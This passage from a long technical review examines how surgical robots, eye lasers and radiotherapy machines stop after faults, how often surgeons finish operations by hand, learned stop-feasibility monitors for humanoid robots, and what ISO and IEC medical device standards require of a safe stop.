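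*ROBODOC® System* (Jung, 2016) describes the robot's interlocks. A sensor measures the force on the cutter. At 1.5 kilograms of force, the robot stops moving and the cutter turns off. At 3 kilograms, both lose power. The software also checks that the cutter's tip stays within a permitted volume, with a margin of 3 mm. It derives this volume from the implant's shape rather than from the file of cutting paths, so an error in that file cannot also corrupt the check. When an interlock acts, the software leaves the normal sequence and starts a recovery routine.

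None of these checks reliably detects a bone that has slipped. The cutter can be at the correct position in the robot's coordinates and meet ordinary resistance while cutting the wrong part of the bone. In a patent assigned to IBM, where the robot originated, Glassman, Hanson and colleagues therefore add a strain gauge that detects slippage between the bone and a fixed reference point.

Mittelstadt and Cohan explain in *Bone motion tracking system* that after a slip, the team has to stop cutting, register the bone again and restart. In one registration method, the robot touches several marker pins in the bone one after another. If the distances between the pins no longer match the scan, the bone has moved during registration.

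Mittelstadt and Cohan's patent proposes replacing most of these stops with a correction. A jointed measuring arm attached to the bone would report its position 10 to 100 times a second. The robot would ignore movements below about half a millimetre or half a degree. For larger movements, it would adjust its coordinates and keep cutting, pausing only if the bone moved by about 10 mm or 10 degrees. This would save time but make the sensor more critical, because a faulty tracker could steer the cutter into the wrong place, whereas a faulty slip detector causes a false stop or misses a slip.

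The successor keeps some means of recovery. Innolitics' *TSolution One Total Knee Application*, a summary of an FDA clearance, lists "bone motion recovery markers" and a mechanical stop button. The markers presumably give the team fixed points for registering the bone again after the robot has milled away part of the surface used for the first registration.

### When the robot should have stopped and did not

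*Unexpected fenestration of the lateral femoral cortex during robot-assisted THA* (Rhyu, Chun and colleagues, 2012) describes a hip replacement in a 73-year-old woman. Registration went normally. Near the end of the milling, the surgeons noticed that the sound had changed and stopped the robot. It had cut a hole about 1.5 cm wide and 8 cm long through the side of the thigh bone. The surgeons repaired the hole with a longer implant, wires and bone from the patient's hip.

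The team had attached the bone-motion monitor less than 5 mm from the clamp. A clamped bone hardly moves near the clamp, even if its far end swings. Rhyu and colleagues tested this on a model by pushing the far end until the robot stopped. The end moved 45 mm before the robot stopped when the monitor was 1 cm from the clamp, and 16 mm when it was 5 cm away. They recommend placing the monitor at least 5 cm from the clamp, and note that the manufacturer's guide did not cover the problem.

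The monitor may have worked as designed, but in a place where there was almost nothing to detect. A log of machine stops would include this case only as a stop by the surgeon. The 16 mm is also a long way for a bone to move before an interlock acts, although pushing on a model by hand is a crude imitation of what happens in surgery.

### How often surgeons finish by hand

Joint replacement is already open surgery, so a conversion here means the surgeon finishes through the same wound with hand-held tools. The literature often calls these operations "aborted" or "abandoned", even though the patient still gets a new joint.

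Rates of conversion from robotic to manual surgery are high. *A Perspective on Robotic Assistance for Knee Arthroplasty* reports that surgeons converted five of the first 100 ROBODOC knee replacements. In a randomised trial of hip replacement, Honl, Dierk and colleagues (2003) reported that surgeons had to complete 13 of 74 robotic operations (18%) manually because the system failed. Liow and colleagues stopped using the robot in 10% of their knee operations.

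The highest abort rate that Liow and colleagues cite, 22%, comes from Chun and colleagues (2011), who studied 100 consecutive planned operations. Of the 22 that surgeons aborted, 21 were knee replacements. Surgeons most often aborted after milling had begun, when the bone was already partly cut. The most common type of error was an "interactive factor", which presumably means a problem between the robot and the patient or staff rather than a defect in the machine alone. Liow and colleagues describe one likely example, the workspace error, in which the robot calculates that the knee lies outside the cutter's reach. They say that careful positioning before staff attach the leg would prevent many of these errors.

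Even 5% is more than 50 times the rate of machine-caused conversions in recent da Vinci data. Most of these series are small and some are early, so the 0.9% average from early da Vinci series is a fairer comparison. The 5% rate is still more than five times that average. ROBODOC may have been less reliable or less adaptable, but surgeons may also have converted more readily because converting did the patient less harm.

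Abandoning the robot can sometimes have serious consequences for the patient. Liow and colleagues report that 3.2% of their patients needed early repeat surgery because of technical errors after the team abandoned the robot. In one case, the surgeon had placed the shin component too far to the side and replaced it 20 months later. The paper's percentages fit a group of 31 patients, which would make 3.2% one person and mean that the team abandoned the robot in about three operations. One repeat surgery in three would be a worrying rate, but three cases are too few to establish it.

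Completing the robotic operation could be harmful too. In Honl and colleagues' trial, the new hip dislocated in 11 of the 61 patients whose robotic operation was completed and in 3 of the 80 who had manual surgery. Eight of the 61 needed repeat surgery for dislocation or a severe limp, and all eight had a ruptured hip-muscle tendon. Honl and colleagues attribute the dislocations to muscle damage. The interlocks offered little protection against this because, as Liow and colleagues note, the robot cannot distinguish one tissue from another, so the surgeon has to hold soft tissue out of the cutter's path or stop the machine.

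FDA reports also suggest that surgeons can nearly always complete a joint replacement. *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty* found 521 reports from 2017 to 2021 on robotic hip replacement in general. Surgeons converted to manual surgery in 71 and cancelled none. Reported delays averaged 18 minutes. At the cancellation rate in the older da Vinci reports, there would have been about 13 cancellations among the 521.

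### What the Australian reports measure

*Failure modes of robotic-assisted arthroplasty platforms in Australia* (Rowe and Rowe, 2026) analysed 140 reports to the Australian regulator from 2012 to 2025. Only six were coded as failures of protective measures, and five of those concerned one product line, the NAVIO/Cori.

All five reports under the protective-measures code describe a missing warning, not a failed interlock. The software is supposed to alert the surgeon when a planned cut at the front of the thigh bone would notch and weaken it, but it did not. Six more reports described the same fault under three other codes, so the protective-measures code covered fewer than half of the 11. Seven of the 11 arrived on one day, which suggests that the company filed them as a batch. In one case the surgeon made too deep a cut and smoothed it by hand.

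The devices also differ from ROBODOC. The surgeon holds the NAVIO/Cori in the hand, and software limits what it can cut. On the MAKO, the surgeon moves an arm that resists at the edge of the planned area. The ROSA Recon has a motorised arm guided by optical tracking. The VELYS also relies on optical tracking, and the fifth product is a navigation system with no arm. The five products do not include ROBODOC or the TSolution One.

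Two MAKO reports come closest to describing a harmful machine stop. The arm locked inside the joint during cutting and locked again after a reboot, and the surgeon had to repeat the cut. Nine others describe cuts beyond the planned limit, some by 1.5 to 3 mm, although the boundary was switched on. **The six protective-measure failures therefore can't be used to estimate how often automatic bone cutters stop or fail to stop.** Because 137 of the 140 reports came from industry, even the total is a poor guide to frequency. Australian hospitals have had to report adverse events since March 2026, which may improve later counts.

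### Eye lasers that lose their grip

Small incision lenticule extraction, or SMILE, corrects short-sightedness. A laser cuts the outline of a thin lens-shaped piece inside the cornea, the clear front of the eye, and the surgeon pulls the piece out through a small opening. A suction cone holds the eye still while the laser cuts. If the patient moves and the suction breaks, the laser switches at once to a repair mode.

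Huang, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Risk factors and incidence of suction loss during small incision lenticule extraction*, found suction loss in 31 of 8,493 eyes (0.37%). Head movement caused 16 of the losses and eye movement caused 15. The rate fell from 2.1% in 2015 to about 0.25% as the surgeon gained experience. Other clinics have reported rates from 0.17% to 5%. The laser's software divides the cutting into stages and recommends a response to suction loss at each stage.

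| Where the laser had got to | Eyes | What the surgeon did |
|---|---|---|
| First 10% of the rear surface | 1 | Restarted with the same settings |
| Remainder of the rear surface | 3 | Switched to LASIK, another laser operation |
| Front surface | 19 | Restarted with the same settings |
| Small opening | 8 | Restarted from the opening |

Twenty-eight of the 31 eyes could have the planned operation. The exception is when the laser has already cut more than a tenth of the rear surface, because a second pass at a slightly different depth could leave an uneven surface or a loose sliver of tissue.

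Resuming after an interruption seems to work well. Chung, Ryu and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical outcomes of the immediate reapplication of small-incision lenticule extraction*, followed 74 patients who lost suction in one eye, had the laser cutting repeated immediately, and had an uneventful operation on the other eye. Comparing each patient's two eyes removes most differences between patients. After six months, 99% of the interrupted eyes and 97% of the others had 20/20 vision without glasses.

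Chung and colleagues conclude that repeating the cut is safe at any stage, including past the 10% mark, but their evidence for repeating it past that mark is weaker. Suction failed during the rear cut in 39 of the eyes, but nobody recorded how far the cut had progressed, and they acknowledge that most of the failures may have happened early. Patients who switched to another operation were not in the study.

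A partial treatment does little harm here because the laser only cuts the tissue. The cut piece stays in place until the surgeon pulls it out, so the team can decide what to do before then.

### Radiotherapy beams that cut out

A linear accelerator, or linac, directs radiation at a tumour from several angles. Patients usually receive the total dose in many sessions, called fractions, over several weeks. Interlocks turn off the beam when a measurement leaves its permitted range.

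The radiotherapy record includes a count of uneventful treatments alongside a count of faults, a pairing the surgical record mostly lacks. In *Operational Insights From the Longitudinal Analysis of a Linear Accelerator Machine Log*, Hoisak, Kim and colleagues (2021) asked staff at a San Diego clinic to record every fault on four linear accelerators, however minor. In 30 months, staff recorded 1,234 faults during about 94,500 fractions, or 13 per thousand. Of these faults, 153 forced the clinic to cancel or rearrange treatments, about one for every 620 fractions. Many faults involved imaging or computers, so not all of them interrupted a beam.

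Kawahara, Nakano and colleagues (2020), in *Formulation of objective indices to quantify machine failure risk analysis*, counted only failures in the middle of a session. Two linacs had 60 such failures in three years. Staff cleared 29 of them within ten minutes, but eight took 100 minutes or more. The most common failures were minor interlocks that needed no new parts or system restart, and staff cleared 18 of these 21 within ten minutes.

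A pause gives damaged cells time to repair themselves. Kawahara and colleagues estimate the effect with a standard model of cell survival. If a session delivers doses D₁ and D₂ with a pause of length T between them, the fraction of cells that survive is

exp[−α(D₁ + D₂) − β(D₁² + D₂² + 2D₁D₂e^(−λT))]

Here α and β describe how sensitive the cells are, and λ is how fast they repair damage. The last term represents damage from the first dose that combines with damage from the second to kill a cell. It shrinks as the pause between doses gets longer, so more cells survive.

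Kawahara and colleagues calculated that a pause of up to ten minutes in a session of 2 gray (the unit of radiation dose) reduces the effective dose by 3.3%, assuming that repair is half complete in 21 minutes. In a session of 3 gray, the loss barely grows between a 40-minute pause (8.0%) and a 100-minute pause (8.2%), because most of the repair has happened by 40 minutes. These figures were not measured in patients, and they assume that the patient eventually receives the rest of the dose. A weakened session matters less in a course of many sessions than in a treatment given as a single large dose, which has no later sessions to dilute the loss, but the model is also less reliable at such large doses.

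*Timing matters* looked at longer breaks, lasting days, in patients with glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer. Median survival was 23 months without interruptions, 20 months after one technical interruption and about 12 months after several interruptions of any kind. The difference after one technical interruption could be due to chance, but the study was small and could easily have missed a real effect. Some of the patients with several breaks were probably sicker to begin with.

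### What makes a stop cheap

In each of these treatments, the tissue changes slowly while the machine is stopped. The clamp holds the bone, and Liow and colleagues' surgeons also limit bleeding with a tourniquet on the thigh. The cornea has no blood vessels. A tumour repairs a few percent of the damage during a pause. By contrast, the nicked artery in the gallbladder operation gets more dangerous every second. Stable tissue matters most because it gives staff time to use whatever other means of recovery they have.

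After a stop, staff also need to know how far the machine had got. A linac's records show how much radiation it has delivered, so staff mainly have to check that the patient is still in position. Resuming is harder with the other two machines, because the movement that triggers the stop also makes the stored position wrong. ROBODOC needs a new registration, and the surgeons in Chung and colleagues' paper relied on marks that showed the original centre of the treatment. Resuming would be harder still on soft organs, which change shape when an instrument lets go of them.

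A recorded position is useful only if the plan can resume from there. The eye laser's plan can resume at most stages, but according to its software it cannot resume during most of the rear cut. ROBODOC can continue milling after a good registration, but *Evidence for robots* counts stops that needed such a registration among the technical complications, which had a total rate of 9.3% in that series. A single figure for whether a machine "can resume" would hide these differences.

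When the plan cannot resume, the patient needs another method and staff who practise it. Joint surgeons can switch to hand tools, and eye surgeons to LASIK. Radiotherapy clinics can move a patient to another linac, although Hoisak and colleagues warn that unfamiliar staff and equipment increase the risk of error. *Managing unplanned radiotherapy interruptions in Italy*, a survey of 104 centres, found that 16% of centres had only one linac and 24% of the doctors followed a set procedure for interruptions.

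Automation may weaken this last protection. Cosendey, Stanovici and colleagues (2021), in *Bone Cuts Accuracy of a System for Total Knee Arthroplasty*, had three surgeons use the TSolution One on 30 model knees. One had more than 15 years of independent practice, and another was not yet replacing knees independently. Every cut was off by less than 3 mm and 3 degrees, and the differences between the surgeons were too small to matter clinically. If the robot had stopped halfway, the least experienced surgeon would have had to finish an operation they could not yet do alone.

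## What should a machine do when stopping is dangerous?

A robot that detects a fault has options besides freezing or carrying on. The table lists six possible fallbacks, roughly from the simplest to the most demanding, and applies each to the worst moment in the gallbladder example, when a clip is half closed on a nicked artery.

| Response | What has to be working | What happens at the half-closed clip |
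|---|---|---|
| Cut power | A switch, and brakes if the arm could sag | The grip may weaken and the artery keeps bleeding |
| Brake and hold | Brakes, or motors and position sensors if the motors do the holding | The clip stays half closed |
| Hold with reduced function | The other arms, and software that has correctly identified the faulty one | Another arm may be able to press on the vessel |
| Finish the current short action | The motors, sensors and controller of the arm with the clip | The clip closes and the bleeding stops |
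| Retreat to a safe position | The same parts, plus a clear path out | Pulling away may tear the artery |
| Hand over | A person who is ready and can reach the patient | Someone presses on the vessel by hand |

A robot can finish its current action, such as closing a clip, then brake and hand over control. If the robot is teleoperated, finishing the action means leaving the surgeon in control for a moment longer.

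The best choice depends on the machine and the task. According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), stopping at once may suit a stationary arm but be unsafe for a robot that is balancing or holding something fragile. A surgical arm is stationary, but it may be holding an artery, so stopping at once may still be unsafe. Whether to retreat also depends on the task. *RoboAssist* (2026) describes a humanoid robot that hands objects to a surgeon. If someone comes unexpectedly close, it interrupts the task, moves away, and resumes only once its monitor classes the situation as safe. Moving away works well in open space, but not when a surgical arm's jaws are closed on tissue.

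### The industrial stop categories

Engineers classify stops by what happens to motion and power. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, summarise the three categories in the international standard IEC 60204-1:

- *Category 0* removes power immediately, so the stop is uncontrolled.
- *Category 1* brings the machine to a controlled stop and then removes power.
- *Category 2* brings it to a controlled stop and leaves the power on.

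Emergency stops generally have to be category 0 or 1, with exceptions where removing power would create another hazard.

The type of stop matters when a robot is working near an artery. Universal Robots, which makes industrial arms, warns in its *Glossary* that the arm can leave its programmed path in a category 0 stop, because each joint brakes as fast as it can. In a category 1 stop, the arm stays on the path. Universal Robots uses category 0 when the robot detects a fault or exceeds a safety limit, and reserves category 1 for the emergency stop button. Using the less precise stop in these cases is reasonable, because a controlled stop relies on the control system, which may be the part that has failed.

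Gao and colleagues generalise this into a "fallback ladder", in which the robot uses the best response that does not depend on a failed component. If the link to the surgeon's console fails, the arm may still be able to hold a grip or back away slowly using its own motors and sensors. If a position sensor in the arm fails, only the brakes or a power cut may be reliable.

The stop categories do not cover finishing an action before stopping. Designers can reduce the need to do so by choosing in advance where the robot may pause. The kidney robot in *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* works through 15 states and pauses for its supervisor's approval before the surface cut and before each deeper one. If the supervisor rejects the planned surface cut, the robot goes back to positioning its camera and plans again. This does the patient little harm because the cut has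 not begun.

*Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (2025) describes a robot that returns to its last known safe state after a fault, then repeats the step or switches to manual control. Unlike a bolt, a cut through a vessel cannot be undone, so the useful pause points in surgery are just before the irreversible steps.

### When is stopping worth the risk?

A simple rule shows how the danger of stopping should affect the decision. Let p be the probability that the fault is real, S the expected harm from stopping, and H the expected harm from continuing if the fault is real. S and H could both be probabilities of serious injury.

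Stopping costs S whether or not there is a fault. Continuing costs H if the fault is real and nothing if it is not, so its expected cost is pH. Stopping is better when pH is greater than S, which means when

p > S/H

The numbers below are illustrative, not measurements.

| Moment in the operation | S | H | Stop if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing is bleeding | 0.002 | 0.5 | 0.4% |
| A small vessel is oozing | 0.02 | 0.5 | 4% |
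| A clip is half closed on an artery | 0.2 | 0.5 | 40% |

When nothing is bleeding, the robot should stop even if the probability of a fault is low. When a clip is half closed, it should stop only if that probability is nearly 50% or higher. A fixed alarm threshold would therefore be wrong in at least one of these situations.

Doctors use the same reasoning to decide whether to treat a patient before the diagnosis is certain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) extends the simple rule to treatment that only partly works. If stopping averts a fraction e of the harm, the threshold becomes S/(eH), so a stop that averts only half the harm doubles the thresholds to 0.8%, 8% and 80%. The extended version also lets patients weigh the two kinds of harm differently.

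The rule also assumes that p, the probability of a fault, does not affect the harms. A failing camera violates this assumption. It makes a fault more likely, and it also makes stopping more dangerous because the team can no longer see the bleeding.

The rule also ignores timing. It compares stopping now with carrying on, but the robot could close the clip first and then stop. That would cut the expected harm from stopping from 0.2 to 0.002, but add two seconds of exposure to the fault. Even if those two seconds carried the full harm of 0.5, finishing first would be better than stopping now if 0.5p + 0.002 were less than 0.2, which means p below 39.6%. If the fault were in a different arm, the two seconds would probably carry much less harm, so finishing first would be better at higher values of p too.

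### Why most stops can be false

The rule requires a value for p, which can be low even when the detector is good. Suppose, again for illustration, that 100 of 100,000 operations have a dangerous fault. The detector catches 99% of these faults and gives a false alarm in 1% of the other operations.

The robot makes 99 true stops and misses one fault. It also makes 999 false stops, which is 1% of the 99,900 operations without a fault. Only 9% of the stops are true, because dangerous faults are so rare.

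Whether that is acceptable depends on S. If each stop causes an average of 0.002 serious injuries, the 1,098 stops cause about 2 and prevent about 50. If every alarm comes when a clip is half closed, the stops still prevent about 50 serious injuries but cause about 220. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.15% to justify stopping at that point.

Keeping false alarms to even 1% of operations is demanding. A check that runs 1,000 times a second runs 7.2 million times in a two-hour operation. If each check were independent, only about one in 700 million could raise a false alarm.

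A second check can prevent most false stops. If it also catches 99% of real faults and wrongly confirms 1% of false alarms, the machine would make 98 true stops and about 10 false ones. But this works only if the two checks fail independently. If both read the same damaged sensor, the second adds very little.

### Humanoid robots that predict whether they can stop

To apply the rule, a robot would have to estimate S from moment to moment. Humanoid robot researchers have begun to work on part of this problem, because a walking robot falls over if someone cuts its power. It has to keep its balance as it stops, which may not always be possible.

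Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, define the chance of a successful stop as

V(x) = Pr(for some T ≤ T_max, x_T is in the terminal set and x_t is in the safe set for all t from 0 to T, given that the stop begins in state x)

The terminal set contains the poses in which the robot has finished stopping, here standing upright with its arms in a set position. The safe set excludes falls, forbidden collisions and joints beyond their limits. V(x) is the probability that the robot, starting from state x, reaches a safe pose in time without an accident on the way. A state is *safely stoppable* if V(x) is at least a chosen level α.

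This probability belongs to a particular fallback. A better way of braking would make more states stoppable without any change to the robot's body.

Nobody can calculate V(x) exactly for a machine with 29 joints, so Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate it. They recorded a Unitree G1 humanoid taking an object from a conveyor cart, carrying it and putting it down. They loaded moments from these recordings into a simulator, ran the fallback from each one, and labelled each result a success or a failure. Training on many of these yes-or-no labels pushes the network's output towards the probability of success.

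Stopping is easy at most moments in the task, so those moments add little to the network's training. Sun and colleagues therefore sampled more densely where the network made its largest errors, then retrained it. In a separate set of simulated runs, the network recognised 87.9% of the unsafe states after training on 7,339 labelled states chosen this way, compared with 78.3% after training on 7,212 evenly spaced states and 89.2% after training on 12,564. The method saves simulation time, but collecting more evenly spaced data works at least as well.

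On five new runs of the physical robot, the network correctly classified 94.1% of unsafe states but only 70.0% of safe ones. Because the monitor triggers a stop whenever its estimate falls below α, the other 30% of safe states could lead to false stops. When the simulated floor had more friction than in training, the network's accuracy on unsafe states fell from 88.8% to 74.7%, because hard braking tipped the robot over the edges of its feet.

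*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (Long, Abbeel and colleagues, 2026) adds a second option for when a stop looks impossible, which is for the robot to relax into a damped fall instead of trying to stay upright. The robot attempts the stop only if two estimates have both been favourable for the last five readings, a tenth of a second in all. One estimate is learned from whether simulated stops succeeded, and the other is based on the body's height, tilt and speed.

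The stopping method worked in 96.4% of 179,650 simulated attempts that began from unfamiliar human movements. In a separate test on familiar movements, the check wrongly approved 31 of 797 stops that ended in a fall (3.9%), while a check using only the latest reading approved 114. However, the stricter first check also refused 1,491 of 15,364 stops that would have succeeded. On the unfamiliar movements, a combined check still approved 18.5% of the stops that failed.

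Long and colleagues also tried the method on a physical G1 robot. The robot failed to stop in 5 of 90 attempts across the three easiest of five motions, and in 28 of 30 attempts for the hardest. The simulator had predicted a 100% failure rate for the hardest motion, so its estimates were useful for recognising when not to attempt a stop.

They acknowledge that their method cannot recognise when a robot is unable to stop now but could stop if it carried on briefly. This limitation matters a great deal for surgery, and the half-closed clip is an example.

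### What would have to change for tissue

The same definition could apply to surgery, but nearly every part of it would need new content.

For a surgical robot, the state x would have to include the patient. A humanoid can measure its own joints and tilt, which largely determine whether it will fall, but a surgical robot's joint sensors don't show whether a clip has sealed an artery or how fast a vessel is bleeding. The robot would have to infer these from the camera image, which blood may obscure.

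The terminal set would have to include only states in which the patient can safely wait for a person to take over. A humanoid robot that has stopped usually stays upright. Long and colleagues followed their simulated robots for another six to eight seconds and saw one fall among 14,793 successful stops from unfamiliar movements. But a patient who is stable for eight seconds can be in danger after three minutes. The definition would therefore also have to require that the risk stays acceptable from time T until T + D, where D is the time a person needs to take over.

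Labels would be harder to produce for surgery than for humanoid robots. Researchers can drop a simulated humanoid thousands of times because the physics of falling is well understood. A surgical simulator would have to predict how inflamed tissue tears and how a nicked artery bleeds, both of which vary between patients. A change in floor friction can cause a humanoid's monitor to make wrong predictions, and an unusually fragile artery could do the same to a surgical monitor. Sun and colleagues also limited their monitor to one known task in one known place, while a surgical monitor would have to work across patients whose anatomy differs.

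Success would become a matter of degree. A stop is imperfect whether the patient loses 50 mL of blood or two litres, but only the larger loss is likely to be life-threatening.

Some actions can't be stopped safely partway through. A surgeon closing a clip on a nicked artery, for example, has to pass through a moment when stopping is dangerous. A robot doing the same could not stay within the set of stoppable states throughout its task, as Sun and colleagues want. It could instead check before it begins, and start to close the clip only if its parts were working properly, the assistant was ready, and the period when it couldn't safely stop was short. Gao and colleagues describe a similar idea, the predictive safety filter, which accepts a command only if the robot can find a safe backup path from the state that command would leave it in.

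### Waiting for a person to take over

A machine that hands over to a person still needs to protect the patient until that person is in control. Gao and colleagues write that if the handover takes longer than the remaining safety margin, the robot needs a safe way to wait. That waiting behaviour has to keep the patient's risk acceptable for at least as long as the handover takes.

The delay starts before anyone touches the robot. Suppose the supervisor takes 10 seconds to notice the alarm and 20 to work out what the robot was doing. Suppose also that undocking takes 40 seconds, about what the slower robot needed in the Dresden drills, and controlling the vessel takes another 60. The total delay, D, is then 130 seconds. An artery bleeding at 100 mL a minute would lose about 220 mL in that time if the robot only froze. If another arm could press on the vessel throughout, the patient would lose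 much less.

The waiting behaviour has to keep working despite the fault that made it necessary. If it needs power, the battery must last for the whole of D. If it relies on a grip that weakens when the motors switch off, as can happen on the da Vinci Si, W may be shorter than the designers expect. Designers should also plan for a slow handover, because if the protection lasts only as long as an average one, about half of all handovers could outlast it.

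*A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) collects 361 requirements for human-robot teams from standards, regulations and research. Some require the robot to remain in a safe state and alert the operator when a transfer of control fails. Another requires designers to base early warnings on how long the person needs to adjust. In the example above, a warning 30 seconds before the robot has to stop would give the person time to notice and understand the problem, reducing the necessary wait from 130 seconds to 100.

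Mavridou and colleagues also want designers to specify who stabilises the situation, who diagnoses the fault and who decides what happens next. In the gallbladder operation, the robot might hold pressure on the artery while the supervisor reads the error and the assistant prepares to take over. If nobody has assigned these jobs, everyone may look at the error message while the artery bleeds.

### The case for a simple stop

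All of this makes the robot more complicated, which is a strong argument for a stop that does the same thing every time. Engineers value such a stop, according to *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026), because a machine that is safe with its power off needs no energy or computation to stay safe. The paper cites a Siemens example in which two monitored switches cut the power, with an estimated rate of dangerous failure of about one in 690 million hours. It has no equivalent figure for the software that keeps a humanoid standing.

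A simple stop is also far easier to test. Engineers have to show that the switch opens and the brakes hold. If the response depends on ten yes-or-no conditions, such as whether a clip is closed or the camera is working, there are 1,024 combinations, and the robot has to identify which one applies to respond correctly.

The most serious objection to state-dependent stopping is that it relies on the robot's estimate of its own state when a fault may have made that estimate wrong. If position readings conflict, for instance, the robot may finish applying a clip in the wrong place and cut the artery it was meant to close. Gao and colleagues warn that a shared fault in power, timing or state estimation can disable both a robot's main controller and its safeguards.

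People benefit from predictability too. An assistant who knows that the arms always freeze after an alarm can reach in at once. If the arms sometimes keep moving for two seconds, the assistant has to wait or risk a collision.

Learned monitors do not yet answer these objections. Sun and colleagues argue that detecting more than 99% of unsafe states meets SIL 2, the second of four levels for grading safety functions. But that percentage comes from simulations of one task, while a safety level covers the whole protective function, including its sensors and hardware. At the same setting, the monitor misjudged 38% of the safe states. Ding and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the monitor, more cautiously describe its output as a probabilistic confidence, not a certifiable guarantee.

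However, the simple stop is easy to verify only because engineers can assume that a machine without power is safe. Ding and colleagues show that this assumption fails for a walking robot, which generally cannot freeze with one foot in the air and has to finish the step. It also fails for the half-closed clip, because the patient could bleed to death even if tests had proved that the brakes work every time.

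A design can combine much of the strength of both approaches. Gao and colleagues describe Simplex, an arrangement in which a complex controller runs the machine and a simpler, verified one takes over when necessary. In surgery, an independent timer could allow up to two seconds to finish placing a clip and then apply the brakes, whatever the main software reported. Engineers could verify that limit without verifying everything the software might do during that time.

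The exception should apply only when the fault has not affected the parts needed to finish the step. If two position sensors disagree in the arm closing the clip, stopping immediately is still better, because the position of the jaws is uncertain. If the sensors are in an idle arm, the robot can brake that arm and close the clip with the other.

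## What do standards and regulators require of a safe stop?

Laws, standards and official guidance all influence how a surgical robot stops, but they are not equally binding. Manufacturers must obey the law. Standards are mostly voluntary, but most manufacturers follow them because regulators accept conformity with many of them as evidence of safety. FDA guidance describes what the agency wants to see in an application, and a manufacturer can take a different approach if it can justify doing so.

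The general safety standards require the manufacturer to work out what could harm the patient and to keep that risk acceptable. They do not contain instructions such as "finish closing the clip, then brake", so what the robot does at a dangerous moment depends on whether the manufacturer thought of that moment.

### From hazard to requirement

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, has some indirect legal force in the United States. The FDA's quality rule now incorporates ISO 13485, a quality-system standard that requires manufacturers to manage risk while developing a product.

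ISO 14971 defines a *hazard* as a potential source of harm, such as a powered arm. A *hazardous situation* exposes someone to the hazard, as when the arm moves wrongly beside an artery. *Risk* combines the probability of harm with its severity. An annex to an earlier edition, since moved to a companion guide, splits the probability into two parts:

P = P₁ × P₂

P₁ is the probability that the hazardous situation occurs, and P₂ is the probability that it then leads to harm.

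The manufacturer decides in advance how much risk it will accept, lists the hazardous situations and estimates the risk of each. If a risk is too high, it must consider remedies in a fixed order: first trying to remove the danger through design, then adding protective measures such as interlocks, and only then relying on warnings and training. By this ranking, some of the da Vinci Si's protection is weak because it is only a warning. When staff cannot safely remove an instrument before a restart, Intuitive Surgical tells them to watch that instrument's arm for movement.

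ISO 14971 also requires the manufacturer to check whether each remedy creates new risks, and this requirement matters most for a stop. Suppose a position sensor fails in 10 of every 100,000 operations, and half of these failures would injure the patient if nothing halted the arm. An interlock prevents those 5 injuries but also causes 100 false stops, so the robot stops in 110 operations. If 2% of the stops come at a dangerous moment, P₁ for that situation is 2.2 per 100,000. If a fifth of those stops injure the patient, P₂ is 0.2 and the interlock causes 0.44 injuries per 100,000 operations.

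The interlock is clearly worth having, because it replaces 5 injuries with 0.44. But a manufacturer that lists only "arm moves wrongly" as a hazard will consider the problem solved. If it also lists "robot stops while a clip is half closed", it has another risk to assess, and might decide that the robot must let the clip close before it stops.

### Essential performance and single faults

IEC 60601-1, the general safety standard for electrical medical equipment, distinguishes *basic safety* from *essential performance*. Basic safety means freedom from unacceptable risk caused directly by physical hazards, such as electric shock or crushing by a moving arm. Essential performance is a clinical function whose loss, or degradation beyond limits set by the manufacturer, would create an unacceptable risk.

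Manufacturers needed help defining essential performance. SurgRob's *FDA workshop on medical robotics standards* (2010), a post on a surgical robotics blog, describes a planned amendment to explain how to identify it and reduce the risks of losing it. The manufacturer still decides what performance is essential, and for a surgical robot that decision can determine whether a stop counts as safe.

Suppose one company defines its robot's essential performance as moving only as the surgeon commands. A robot that brakes with a clip half closed meets that requirement, because it has not moved wrongly. If another company also requires its robot to keep control of any tissue it is holding, the same stop fails when the grip weakens and the artery bleeds. Only the second company would have to prove that the grip lasts, even if both used identical brakes and ran identical tests.

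There is a reasonable case for the first company's choice, but it assumes that somebody can take over quickly enough. A surgeon can convert to open surgery, so the robot is not keeping the patient alive as a ventilator does, and promising too much could make the machine more complicated. But if the patient might lose a dangerous amount of blood during the handover, holding the vessel seems essential under the standard's definition.

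The standard also requires equipment to remain free of unacceptable risk in a *single fault condition*, in which one safeguard is defective or one abnormal condition is present. In the sensor example, the manufacturer has to consider a failure of the sensor or the interlock alone, but generally does not have to make the robot safe when both fail independently.

That is reasonable only if the robot reveals the first failure before the second occurs. A brake failure might go unnoticed for months, until a sensor also fails and nothing can stop the arm. The standard therefore allows a pair of safeguards if the equipment will detect the first failure in time, or if the chance of the second safeguard failing during the equipment's expected life is negligible. Testing the brakes at each start-up is one way to meet the first condition.

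Bleeding is a foreseeable part of surgery, not a fault in the robot, so the manufacturer can't dismiss a sensor failure during bleeding as a "double fault". The manufacturer has to consider a single machine fault at every foreseeable stage of the operation, including the worst one.

### Stops, movement and getting the patient free

IEC 80601-2-77 (2019), the surgical robot standard that Chinzei helped draft, is a "particular" standard, meaning it adds to or modifies IEC 60601-1 for one type of equipment. It covers equipment with a computer-controlled mechanism that helps place or manipulate surgical instruments. This description doesn't specify who chooses the mechanism's movements, so it could apply to a machine that carries out a plan automatically as well as to a da Vinci.

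IEC 60601-1 sets the basic requirements for an emergency stop. Where a machine needs one, a single action must halt the movement, and the operator must be able to reach the control easily. Using it must not introduce a further unacceptable risk or interfere with whatever is needed to remove the original danger. If pressing the button releases the grip on an artery, for example, the stop has introduced another risk even though it halted the movement.

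The general standard also requires a quick and safe way to release the patient after a breakdown, a power failure or an emergency stop, without dangerous uncontrolled movements of the equipment. The manual jaw release on the da Vinci Si serves this purpose, and its clockwise exception for clip appliers shows why safety matters as much as speed. The standard sets no time limit, so the manufacturer has to decide how quickly staff must be able to release a bleeding patient from an attached arm.

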